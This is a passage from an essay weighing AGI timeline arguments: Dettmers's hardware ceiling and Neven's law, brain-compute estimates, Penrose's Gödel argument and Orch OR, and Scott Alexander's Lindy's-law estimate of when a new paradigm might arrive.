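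### Neven's law

The precise dates come from Neven's law, the claim that quantum computers are gaining on classical ones at a doubly exponential rate. Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, made the claim in 2019. In exponential growth a number keeps doubling, as in 2, 4, 8, 16, 32. In doubly exponential growth the exponent keeps doubling, which gives 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536.

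The law combines two kinds of growth. Each extra qubit doubles the number of weights needed to describe the machine, and so doubles the work of simulating it by brute force on a classical computer. If engineers also double the number of usable qubits at regular intervals, each doubling squares that work. Describing fifty qubits takes about 10^15 weights, and describing a hundred takes about 10^30. At that rate, a quantum computer that barely overtook classical computers in 2035 would be far ahead of them by 2037, which is why Dettmers's window is so narrow.

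The evidence for the law was thin. *Quanta Magazine* reported in June 2019 that Neven's team could reproduce its chip's calculation on a laptop in December 2018, but needed a powerful desktop computer in January and Google's server network in February. A few data points from one laboratory over one winter cannot distinguish doubly exponential growth from growth that is merely fast. Google's best-known chips then went from 53 qubits in 2019 to 105 in 2024, or one doubling in five years. That still agrees with Neven's law in a sense, because the law sets no doubling time, but it does not support a date of 2035.

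More importantly, the law measures how hard a quantum computer is to simulate, not how useful it is. The weather is also very hard to simulate, but that doesn't make it useful for training a language model. Whether quantum computers could speed up learning depends on algorithms, and Dettmers had none to cite.

He also made the date depend on error correction. If its overhead grew exponentially, he wrote, quantum computers would be interesting for chemistry but useless for AI, and he thought the data available in 2020 suggested that it did. His 2035 date therefore assumed slower growth than he thought the evidence suggested. In theory, however, the overhead grows slowly once the physical qubits are good enough.

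### How much computation a brain does

Dettmers's confidence that ordinary computers would fall short goes back to his earlier estimate of the brain's computing power. In *The Brain vs Deep Learning Part I*, Dettmers (2015) argued that a single neuron resembles a whole convolutional network, the kind of neural network used for recognising images. From this comparison he estimated that the brain performs at least 10^21 FLOP per second, where a FLOP is one basic step of arithmetic. He concluded that a technological singularity, meaning runaway growth in machine intelligence, was unlikely this century.

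Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, gives much lower estimates. One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between neurons, at roughly 10^13 to 10^15 per second. He allowed 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, for a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that a computer would need more than 10^21.

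An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The largest clusters have 100,000 chips or more, though training typically uses about a fifth of their peak speed.

| Brain estimate or machine | FLOP per second |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's signal count, low end | 10^13 |
| Carlsmith's "more likely than not enough" | 10^15 |
| One H100 at peak speed | 10^15 |
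| Carlsmith's signal count, high end | 10^17 |
| 100,000 H100s at a fifth of peak speed | 2 × 10^19 |
| 100,000 H100s at peak speed | 10^20 |
| Dettmers's 2015 estimate | 10^21 |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, one chip is enough. A large cluster provides 200 times the computing power at the top of his range even when most of its capacity is unused, and at peak speed it comes within a factor of ten of Dettmers's estimate.

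The two men were partly estimating different things. Simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator takes far more arithmetic than the calculator itself performs, and there is no reason to do it if you only want the sums. Similarly, a computer might match what a neuron contributes to thought without reproducing its chemistry. Early critics of Dettmers's essay also objected that he assumed neurons fire 200 times a second, when the average is about once a second or less. *Comments on "The Singularity is Nowhere Near"* is a longer rebuttal of the 10^21 figure. In December 2025, its author added a note disowning many details of the opening section but expressing more confidence than ever in the rest.

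The estimate matters for cost even if it doesn't settle whether AGI is possible. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* concedes that a scenario in which AGI uses teleoperated robots for physical work is basically unworkable if each robot needs 10,000 high-end GPUs. Each robot would need about a million H100s on Dettmers's estimate and one on Carlsmith's central estimate.

Dettmers could reply that his case rests on more than raw arithmetic, since the brain is also far denser and uses far less energy. That is true, but a data centre can be much larger than a brain and use much more power. The comparison also poses a problem for his opponents. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, developers have for years had enough hardware to run a human-level mind, so they must have lacked the right software. The question would then be whether AI needs a new idea, as LeCun, Sutton and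 others think, and quantum computers would be irrelevant.

### What happened to the ceiling

Dettmers's forecast can also be compared with what developers did next. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the leading language model when he wrote, puts its training compute at about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If his ceiling applies to training compute, it comes out as follows:

two orders of magnitude from hardware: 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

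one more from network design: 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

two more from network design: 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP

*AI in 2025*, a review of that year's progress, estimates that Llama 3 405B took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, or 130 times as much as GPT-3. It puts Grok 4 at about 3 × 10^26 and GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26, which is roughly 1,300 times GPT-3's total. Developers had therefore reached the lower end of Dettmers's whole range within five years, but the upper end was still a factor of eight away.

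This is a somewhat unfair test because Dettmers wrote of "additional capability" and did not say exactly how he measured it. Developers also got much of the growth by buying more chips and running them for longer, which does not require faster chips. But Dettmers had considered this possibility and rejected it because he thought communication between chips would limit the size of a cluster. So far that limit has been looser than he expected. His prediction that models would "not improve much further" after the next couple of years was wrong.

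Lockwood (2026) has a better case that the extra computing power did little to improve the models. *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* says that Microsoft and OpenAI built an enormous supercomputer and used its full capability to train a successor to GPT-4, but the resulting model "wasn't very good". Lockwood spent that year supporting such a training run at Microsoft, and concluded that building enormous machines to train enormous models was not worth the trouble. *AI in 2025* agrees that the larger runs had less effect, and notes that apparently smaller models with better post-training came to dominate all three of the models above. But it attributes this mainly to the cost of serving giant models to users on the available hardware, and sees no breakdown in the scaling laws. If that is right, the obstacle should ease as chips with more memory arrive.

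In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, the research organisation Forethought differs from Dettmers mainly on software. Forethought estimates that chip technology could add about two orders of magnitude within the current paradigm, the same number Dettmers gave for hardware in 2020. It could add about six in total if chips approached Landauer's limit, the least energy a computer must give off as heat when it erases a bit. Forethought estimates that software could add about thirteen orders of magnitude, compared with Dettmers's one or two.

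Thirteen orders of magnitude is too large an extrapolation to rely on heavily. Forethought also counts every improvement in algorithms, because it measures effective compute, whereas Dettmers considered only networks that use more chips efficiently. But his argument depends on software gains being small. If better algorithms supplied even four or five orders of magnitude, classical computers could go well past his ceiling without quantum computers.

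### The essay of December 2025

By the end of 2025, Dettmers was an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon University and a research scientist at the Allen Institute for AI, well known for methods that let large models run on modest hardware. His December essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (Dettmers, 2025), never mentions quantum computing. He had based the date in his earlier forecast on it, and he does not explain why he left it out. A reader complained in a comment under the essay that he had ignored analog chips too.

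He kept the argument about hardware and gave it in more detail. A chip has to bring data to the place where it does arithmetic, and he argued that the resources this takes grow disproportionately with distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with memory, so memory now takes up nearly all of a chip's area. He said a chip capable of ten exaflops (10^19 operations per second) would be easy to build but useless, because no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

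The physics behind this is sound. According to *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*, a January 2026 slide deck by Stanford computer architect John Hennessy, multiplying two 16-bit numbers typically takes 1.1 picojoules, reading from the nearest cache takes 10, and reading from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600. A program that read from outside memory for every multiplication would use more than 99.9% of the combined energy on those reads.

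Dettmers also claimed that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018. He attributed all later gains to features that engineers can add only once, such as circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices, faster memory, and shorter numbers. Going from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, for example, roughly doubles the arithmetic a chip can do, and going to 4 bits doubles it again, but only two more halvings are possible before one bit is left. He thought the useful halvings had already happened. The weakness in his argument is that GPU buyers benefit from one-off improvements too, and a long run of them, such as the six he lists, is hard to tell apart from a trend.

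From this he predicted that AI had "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". He accepts the scaling laws, but says that each equal step of improvement needs several times more computing power than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that each step needs ten times as much. While GPU computing also became ten times cheaper between steps, each step cost the same. Once it stops getting cheaper, the next step costs ten times as much and the one after that a hundred times. He also expected improvements in how racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

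The definition of AGI had also changed, and now required doing everything humans can do, including physical work, which he called the largest sector of the economy. He argued that robot learning follows similar scaling laws but that data from the physical world is too expensive to collect. He added that specialised machines already run factories well and that he would rather fold his own laundry. These are mostly reasons why general robots might not be profitable, and they leave open whether anyone could build one. They also have little bearing on AGI as cognitive work.

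In another passage, Dettmers undercut the premise of his 2020 forecast, that intelligence is all about computing power. He praised the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai for reaching frontier performance without many resources, and warned that better research could turn the large laboratories' hardware into a liability. His own work offers similar evidence. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he recounts raising a small model's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs, from 0% to 24%, at a time when GPT-4o scored 25%. The first gains, up to 14%, came from repairing the model's badly formed requests to its tools. But such repairs only release an ability the model already has, and nobody can repeat them indefinitely.

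### Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu answered within days in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at Together AI, where he leads work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's operations on GPUs. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity. When models answer users, the share is often below 10%. Fu thinks that designing software and hardware together, and training with 4-bit numbers, could recover much of the unused capacity.

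Using the chips perfectly would make training five times faster, though a doubling is more realistic. Either gain would be useful, but training compute has lately grown about fourfold a year, so a fivefold speedup equals only about one year's growth and a doubling about half a year's. There is more room for improvement in answering users, where raising chip utilization from 5% to 50% would be a tenfold gain.

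Dettmers and Fu are partly describing the same fact. Much of the chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused because they are waiting for data, which is Dettmers's point about memory. Fu thinks programmers can reduce this waiting, and his work on FlashAttention gives him grounds to think so. FlashAttention reorders the transformer's central calculation so that intermediate results stay in fast memory on the chip instead of moving back and forth. Programmers can reduce data movement in this way but cannot eliminate it.

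Fu also argues that developers trained the models of late 2025 on older hardware, so nobody could judge from them what clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs would produce. A disappointing year for models was therefore weak evidence that gains from better hardware had run out.

The two men debated on a podcast in January 2026 and, according to the notes to Turck (2026), *The End of GPU Scaling?*, agreed on much of what AI could already do. Fu said that AI agents had become useful even for writing GPU kernels, which he considered among the hardest programming jobs. Dettmers said that agents should write 90% of code and text. He disclosed the same month that an AI model had written more than 95% of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen* from his dictation.

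Dettmers's one or two years run until the end of 2026 or 2027, so his deadline has not fully passed. The mathematical proofs and software repairs that DeepMind's researchers describe in their 2026 report suggest that the field has not plateaued. However, developers may have achieved those results through far larger budgets or better training, so the results don't prove that GPUs are still improving in performance per dollar, and Dettmers could be right about that even if he is wrong about AGI.

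## The view that the human mind depends on quantum physics

Dettmers wanted quantum computers for their speed, and he did not think the brain itself gains anything useful from quantum computing. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human understanding involves something no computer could reproduce, however fast, and he looks for its source in quantum physics. If his argument is sound, it rules out quantum computers as a route to AGI, along with conventional ones.

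### From Gödel's theorem to uncomputable thought

Penrose's argument is about proving that a computation will never halt. A program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever, because the sum of two even numbers is always even. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes probably runs forever too, but nobody has proved it. Suppose mathematicians settle such questions by following a fixed algorithm, A, which halts only after determining that a given program will run forever. Suppose also that A is sound, meaning that these determinations are always correct.

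All the programs that take a number as input can be numbered, and C_q(n) denotes program q running on input n. To examine that computation, A takes both q and n as inputs, so its run is written A(q, n).

1. Use A only on programs that run on their own number, so that q = n. The procedure A(n, n) needs just one input.
2. A(n, n) is therefore a program on the list. If its number is k, then A(n, n) = C_k(n) for every n.
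3. Set n = k. Then A(k, k) = C_k(k), so A is examining its own computation.
4. If this computation halted, A would have established that it never halts, which would be a mistake. A makes no mistakes, so the computation never halts.

These steps prove that C_k(k) runs forever, but A cannot establish this, because it would have to halt to do so. A person who trusts A therefore knows something that A can never establish. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 is the corresponding result for formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof. If such a system is consistent, covers basic arithmetic and has theorems that a computer could list, some true statements about numbers have no proof in it.

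Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not find truths by following any algorithm they could know to be sound. The philosopher John Lucas made a similar argument in 1959, and most scholars reject the argument. Replying to nine critics of his second book, Penrose (1996) acknowledged three logically possible ways to avoid this conclusion. Human mathematical reasoning might be unsound, its algorithm might be unknowable, or people might know the algorithm without being able to tell that it is the one they use. He finds all three implausible, partly because he cannot see how natural selection would have produced an algorithm good enough for advanced set theory, which was no use to our ancestors. He thinks evolution favoured a general capacity to understand. That seems right, but such a capacity could also be computational, and the ability to do set theory could be a by-product of it.

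### Whether people can trust their own reasoning

The weak point in Penrose's argument is the assumption that human reasoning is consistent and that people can know this. Chalmers (1995) pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that Penrose's book contains a second argument, which most critics had missed. In this argument, F is a system containing every method of proof available to people, and a mathematician supposes "I am F". She trusts her own methods, so she infers that F is sound and remains sound when she adds the statement "I am F" to it. Gödel's theorem then gives her a true statement that the enlarged system cannot prove. But she has just derived that statement from the supposition "I am F", so the enlarged system should be able to prove it. Penrose concludes from this contradiction that she cannot be F.

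Chalmers objected that the contradiction comes from her certainty that she is sound, so F need not be the problem. Penrose replied that such certainty causes no contradiction if the reasoner judges only whether computations halt. He pointed out that an imaginary reasoner that always answered these questions correctly could consistently believe in its own soundness.

Penrose's reply is correct. No algorithm can answer every such question, so his imaginary reasoner is not a computer. The example shows that a non-computational mind could trust its own reasoning completely, but it leaves open whether human minds do. A defender of AI can accept all of Gödel's mathematics and conclude that people are computational and cannot be certain that their reasoning is consistent.

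Historical examples give this some support. Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, built a theory of sets that turned out to be inconsistent, and Alfred Kempe published a faulty proof that four colours are enough for any map. Penrose calls these errors correctable and says that mathematicians strive towards an ideal standard against which they can detect them. He warns that science would collapse if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But Frege trusted his system before anyone found the fault, so seeming to see that a system is sound doesn't guarantee that it is. The question is simpler for a forecast, because AGI has to match actual people, who make mistakes.

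Another objection is that the algorithm in a brain would be far too complicated for anyone to know. Penrose anticipated this. He considered a robot trained by neural networks, evolution and random inputs, and granted that the result might be almost unimaginably complicated. But he argued that its makers would still know the procedure that produced it, and could use that knowledge to construct the formal system the robot represents. Language models fit this description fairly well, since their developers know the training code but understand little of what the network has learned. However, knowing how a system was produced does not show that everything it asserts is true, so the argument again depends on excluding errors.

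Penrose also wrote in 1996 that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could manage the fluent, intelligent-sounding dialogue he had invented for one in his book. He expected sensitive questioning to expose a machine's lack of understanding. Language models now routinely converse fluently, and the proofs in the DeepMind report suggest that computers can do a good deal of serious mathematics without any new physics. This does not refute Penrose, since he could say that questioners have not yet probed hard enough, but the difference he predicted between machines and people has become harder to find.

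### Gravity and microtubules

If thought is uncomputable and the brain is a physical object, some law of physics must be uncomputable too. Penrose looks for it in a gap in quantum theory. A quantum system's superposition evolves smoothly until someone measures it, and the measurement yields a single result. Penrose thinks these two procedures do not fit together and that the change to a single result, called collapse, is a physical event that needs no observer.

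His explanation uses gravity. In Einstein's theory mass curves spacetime, so a mass in a superposition of two places involves two different curvatures at once. Penrose proposes that this is unstable and collapses on its own after a time of roughly

t = ħ / E_G

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and E_G is the gravitational energy of separating the two versions of the mass. A larger separated mass makes E_G larger and the collapse faster. Nature then selects one version, and Penrose suggests that this choice is the uncomputable step. Closely related collapse theories make the choice random, and he describes his reasons for expecting something uncomputable as "admittedly far from conclusive". The theory that would settle it does not exist yet.

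Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, suggested that this might happen in microtubules, hollow tubes about 24 nanometres wide that help cells keep their shape. In *orch or*, he recalls that Penrose needed a quantum computer in the brain and that microtubules seemed perfectly suited. The tubes are made of tubulin, a protein that can switch between shapes. In the theory the two men developed, orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), many tubulins enter a joint superposition of shapes, which collapses by Penrose's rule and produces a moment of consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose (2014), in *Consciousness in the Universe*, add that these processes regulate activity at the synapses, so they would affect what a person does as well as feels.

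*Quantum Theories of Consciousness*, a critical review (Ma and Wang, 2026), explains that the original version of the theory set the collapse time at 25 milliseconds to match a 40-hertz brain rhythm. This required about 2 × 10^10 tubulins, roughly the number in a few thousand neurons. The 2014 version allowed a collapse time of 10^-7 seconds, which is easier to achieve but requires about 10^15 tubulins in one superposition, 50,000 times as many.

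### How long a quantum state lasts in the brain

A superposition is useful only while it is isolated from its surroundings. When a water molecule bounces off an ion, the molecule's new path depends on where the ion was, and this is enough to destroy a superposition of two positions of the ion. Physicists call this decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence happens in the brain.

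Tegmark first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would then be both inside and outside the cell membrane, some ten nanometres apart, and a collision involving any one of them would end the superposition. He estimated that this takes about 10^-20 seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical kink that travels along the tube, in a superposition of two positions. Counting only the electrical pull of the nearest ion, he estimated that this superposition would last 10^-13 seconds, whereas the kink needs about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross even a short tube.

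In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted that superpositions of firing neurons are unlikely, but said that Orch OR uses neither these nor the kink Tegmark analyzed. In their theory, the tubulins' atomic nuclei are displaced by about the width of a nucleus, about ten million times less than Tegmark assumed. They replaced the electric charge in his calculation with a weaker dipole, allowed for the way water shields electrical forces, and calculated that the superposition would last 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds. They estimated that it would last 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds if a gel of the protein actin shields whole bundles of microtubules.

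| Process or estimate | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Neuron in superposition, Tegmark | 10^-20 to 10^-19 |
| Microtubule, Tegmark | 10^-13 |
| Collapse time in the 2014 version of Orch OR | 10^-7 |
| Microtubule, Hagan and colleagues | 10^-5 to 10^-4 |
| Firing of a neuron | 10^-4 to 10^-3 |
| Microtubules in gel, Hagan and colleagues | 10^-2 to 10^-1 |
| Collapse time in the original Orch OR | 2.5 × 10^-2 |
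| Speech, thought and movement | 10^-2 to 1 |

Decoherence time in these formulas is inversely proportional to the separation, so the smaller separation accounts for most of the difference between the two microtubule estimates. That separation comes from the theory, and no one has measured it in a brain. Hagan and colleagues fairly criticize the formula itself because it makes quantum states decay faster as the temperature approaches absolute zero, the opposite of what experimenters see. *Quantum Models of Mind*, a 2004 paper, replies that they applied this criticism to the wrong range of temperatures. Tegmark's calculation is therefore strong evidence against quantum states of whole neurons and weaker evidence against Orch OR. Even with the more favorable numbers, the original version of the theory works only with the shielding gel.

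### Microtubules and anaesthetics

Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics remove consciousness by disturbing quantum processes in microtubules. If so, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay the effect of an anaesthetic. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this on eight male rats. The researchers gave each rat the anaesthetic gas isoflurane in repeated sessions, before and after an injection of epothilone B, and timed how long the rat could still turn itself over from its back. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug. After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose this ability, and seven of the eight were slower.

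All the sessions with the drug came after the sessions without it, so the rats might have built up a tolerance to the gas. Four rats that never received the drug also slowed by 69 seconds between the early and late sessions of a longer series. Khan and colleagues estimated that tolerance could explain about 40 seconds of the increase in the main group. But when they excluded eight outliers, the 95% confidence interval for the whole increase was 13 to 43 seconds, so tolerance might explain all of it. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study in mice broadly replicated the result with other drugs that act on microtubules, which makes a real effect more likely.

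If the effect is real, it shows that microtubules matter for anaesthesia, but it could have a non-quantum explanation. Microtubules carry supplies to the synapses, and *Macroscopic Quantum Effects in the Brain* describes how disrupting this transport could reduce signalling between neurons. *General anesthesia and depth of anesthesia (DoA) evaluation methods in laboratory animals* gives the standard account of isoflurane, which is that it mainly strengthens the brain's inhibitory signals through GABA-A receptors.

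Other experiments bear more directly on quantum physics but were done in conditions less like those of a working brain. In 2023 a team used light to excite the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules and measured how far the energy travelled. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang think ordinary hopping of energy from molecule to molecule does not easily explain the distance, but they note that most such evidence comes from preparations outside the living brain. In 2024 another team reported that large networks of tryptophan emit ultraviolet light cooperatively. *Dimensional Convergence at the Nanoscale*, published in October 2026, still lists testing whether anaesthetics disrupt this effect as a proposal. None of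 these experiments detected a superposition of tubulin shapes or a collapse caused by gravity.

### Why this does not make quantum computers a route to AGI

Even if Penrose is right about everything, a quantum computer would not help, because it cannot compute anything that a classical computer could not compute with enough time and memory. A classical computer can simulate its qubits by tracking their weights as precisely as necessary and then picking a result at random with the right probabilities. This is hopelessly slow for a few hundred qubits, but a problem counts as computable however long the computation takes. A standard quantum computer therefore cannot decide, for every program, whether it halts.

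Penrose requires even more. He says his reasoning would apply equally to an imaginary machine with a built-in device for solving the halting problem. He wants a change in physics at least as deep as the one from Newton's gravity to Einstein's.

In Orch OR, the uncomputable element is nature's choice at the moment of collapse. Engineers who build quantum computers try to prevent collapse until they read out the answer, and adding qubits would not give the machine a new law of physics. The literature can be confusing on this point, because Hagan and colleagues write that a form of quantum computation in the brain might supply the uncomputable element, and Tegmark took Penrose to be saying that only a quantum computer could simulate a brain.

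If Penrose is right, physicists would first have to find the new theory, and engineers would then have to build a device that exploits it. The argument does not rule this out, but no present trend lets us estimate when it would happen. A forecaster who gives Penrose a 5% chance of being right should therefore put most of that 5% long after 2035 or under "never", rather than on the years when companies promise large quantum computers.

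A weaker claim, which would give quantum hardware more of a role, is that the brain uses quantum effects to do ordinary computations more efficiently. Researchers have reported quantum effects in photosynthesis and in birds' magnetic sense. If the brain also uses them, estimates of its computing power based on counting signals between neurons would be too low, and a quantum computer might make up the difference by speeding up the right calculations. The hypothesis is reasonable, but nobody has shown that the brain computes this way, and Tegmark's figures make it unlikely at the level of whole neurons.

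Orch OR could also be true as a theory of consciousness without affecting the date of AGI. A machine that diagnoses illnesses and writes software as well as people do would meet the definition of AGI even if it felt nothing. Penrose thinks such a machine would have to be conscious, because he believes that understanding requires consciousness. He also believes that understanding is uncomputable, but that claim rests on the argument from Gödel, and the rat experiments cannot support it.

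## The view that scaling will suffice or will bring the next paradigm with it

Dettmers and Penrose argued that adding more ordinary chips would never produce a human-level mind. Many people in AI disagree. Some think the current paradigm will reach AGI with the additions developers are already working on. Others grant that it may stall, but expect researchers to replace it so quickly that the stall would hardly delay AGI.

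The case for continuing with current methods rests mainly on trends. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines computing power with gains from better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. By their estimate, each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend 2.5 times as many dollars, and algorithms need only a third of the computation for the same result. Together these multiply effective compute by 11.25, which they round down to ten. At that rate, developers would have a thousand times today's effective compute in three years. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening so far, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

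But better algorithms may not be a source of growth independent of scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with and without the period's main innovations and found that these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. In MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the same team traces most of the gains to innovations that save a larger share of computation in larger training runs.

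The main example is the transformer, which replaced an older kind of language network called the LSTM. Steven Byrnes (2026) explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that if the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018, a statistician would record a tenfold gain from algorithms over those years, even if nobody had improved the transformer. If that is roughly what happened, slower growth in computing power would also slow the measured gains from algorithms. More of the field's progress would also have come from one big idea than its smooth curves suggest, whereas Genewein and colleagues credit many small improvements.

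### Alexander's estimate of the wait

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI, and asks how long a replacement would take. He lists the landmarks on the way to today's chatbots: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and chains of reasoning in 2024. He then asks where along this path AGI would branch off. Since even LeCun and Marcus would keep deep learning in some form, he reasons that the missing idea is probably about as big as the transformer, or at most as big as deep learning.

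To estimate the wait he uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something which has lasted n years will, at the median, last n more. If the last comparable shift came t years ago, the chance that the next one takes longer than s years is

P(wait longer than s) = t / (t + s)

One way to derive this is to suppose that today is a random point in the gap between two shifts, t years after the first. There is then a 50% chance that we are in the first half of the gap, with more than t years to go, and a 25% chance that we are in the last quarter, with less than t/3 years to go.

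The transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25% chance of an equally large shift within three years and a 50% chance within nine. Deep learning is 16 years old by Alexander's dating, which gives a 25% chance of a shift as large as that one within about five years and a 50% chance within 16. He concludes that even people who think AGI needs a new paradigm should see a 25% chance of that paradigm arriving in the next three to five years, which is about when believers in language models expect AGI.

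Extending the calculation to the end of 2035, nine years away, gives a 50% chance (9/18) of a shift the size of the transformer and a 36% chance (9/25) of one the size of deep learning. These odds support short timelines less than Alexander's title suggests. By his arithmetic, someone who is sure that AGI needs a new idea as big as deep learning should put a 64% chance on that idea arriving after 2035 and a 25% chance on it taking more than 48 years. Alexander has a good argument against dismissing AGI as remote, but he hasn't shown that a late median forecast is unreasonable.

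### Which shifts to count, and from when

The answer depends almost entirely on which past shift one compares the missing idea to.

| Last comparable shift | Years ago | Chance of another by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 | 82% |
| Training on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 69% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 50% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 36% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 13% |

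The probability given by Lindy's law therefore depends mostly on how big one judges the missing idea to be. The wait should be short if continual learning turns out to be an addition like chains of reasoning, but if Penrose is right, nothing on the list is comparable. The list also contains only methods, so it has no past gap from which to estimate when a new kind of hardware, such as a useful quantum computer, would arrive.

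Alexander's dates are not quite consistent either. He counts the transformer from its invention but deep learning from about when it began to work well. Backpropagation, the procedure that trains deep networks, became widely known in 1986. Counting deep learning from that year lowers the 36% to 18%. Counting the transformer from its first major commercial success, ChatGPT in 2022, raises the 50% to 69%.

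One could also look at completed gaps, such as the 43 years before deep learning. Another gap of that length would end in 2053. Alexander anticipates the worry that the easy discoveries come first, and replies that fields also attract more researchers over time, which usually keeps the pace of advances about constant. He adds that AI has grown faster than perhaps any field before it. That is a good reason to expect a gap shorter than 43 years, though we can't tell from it how much shorter.

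He also assumes that one shift would be enough. Sutskever complains about sample efficiency and Karpathy about continual learning, and these problems may need different solutions. If AGI needs two shifts the size of the transformer, and each has an independent 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, the chance of having both by then is 25%. The same researchers and money would probably drive both, so the real figure should be between 25% and 50%.

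### From a new idea to a working system

Alexander thinks a new idea could take less time to develop than the transformer did. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but he says developers spent most of those years scaling up. Today's companies already have huge clusters, so he thinks any of them could quickly give a new method enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

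Scaling caused only part of the delay. Alexander himself lists training on human feedback, which helped turn a text predictor into a usable chatbot, as a separate discovery of 2022. Developers have also spent years refining everything around the transformer. Byrnes notes that Karpathy recently matched GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for $73, while the original cost about $43,000 to train. Byrnes roughly divides this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips, and 8 from better data. A new method would benefit from the cheaper hardware immediately, but developers might have to redo much of the other work, especially if the method learned from video or from acting in the world, where results can take months to arrive.

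If a mature system took two years to follow the discovery, the discovery would have to come by the end of 2033 for the system to exist by the end of 2035. That delay lowers the chance of a mature system by the end of 2035 from 50% to 44% for a transformer-sized shift, and from 36% to 30% for one the size of deep learning. A five-year delay lowers the chances to 31% and 20%, respectively.

Alexander also makes an argument that doesn't depend on Lindy's law. In the past, he says, new paradigms allowed scaling to continue when an old one stopped turning computing power into results efficiently. He thinks leading companies won't risk an alternative while language models keep improving. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the companies try the proposals they already have, after which progress would resume where it stopped and at the same rate.

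Something like this happened in 2024. As larger pretraining runs began to bring less impressive gains, developers made large gains by training models to reason at length. But this added to existing models, and a few months seems less likely to be enough to replace them. The transformer's lead over the LSTM was smaller in small training runs, so a better successor to the transformer could easily look unremarkable in a small laboratory. If Alexander is right that the big companies won't test alternatives at scale until they have to, they would start with many proposals and little idea which one works.

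Readers of Astral Codex Ten disagreed about whether companies are already searching for a new paradigm. One thought they were working hard on every available route, and gave Sutskever's company as an example. Another replied that a company training a new model every couple of months has little reason to scale up a model that learns continually, since customers would have to start over with each upgrade.

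### AI that does AI research

Lindy's law is based on calendar years, but new ideas come from research, which AI could speed up. If AI tripled the speed of research, for example, the nine years to the end of 2035 would contain 27 years of work at today's pace. The chance of a transformer-sized shift would rise from 50% to 75%, and the chance of one the size of deep learning from 36% to 63%. Alexander expects AI to speed up research, which is partly why he thinks Lindy's law is too cautious.

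Anthropic has published some evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, discusses CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the test fifteen months later. The company also cites METR, an organisation that measures the length of task a model can complete, in human working time. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the effect inside the company, though The Decoder's headline puts the share of code above 90%.

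A large share of the code is not the same as a large increase in the speed of research. According to The Next Web, Claude writes code so quickly that the human reviewers have become the bottleneck. Anthropic recognised this as a case of Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

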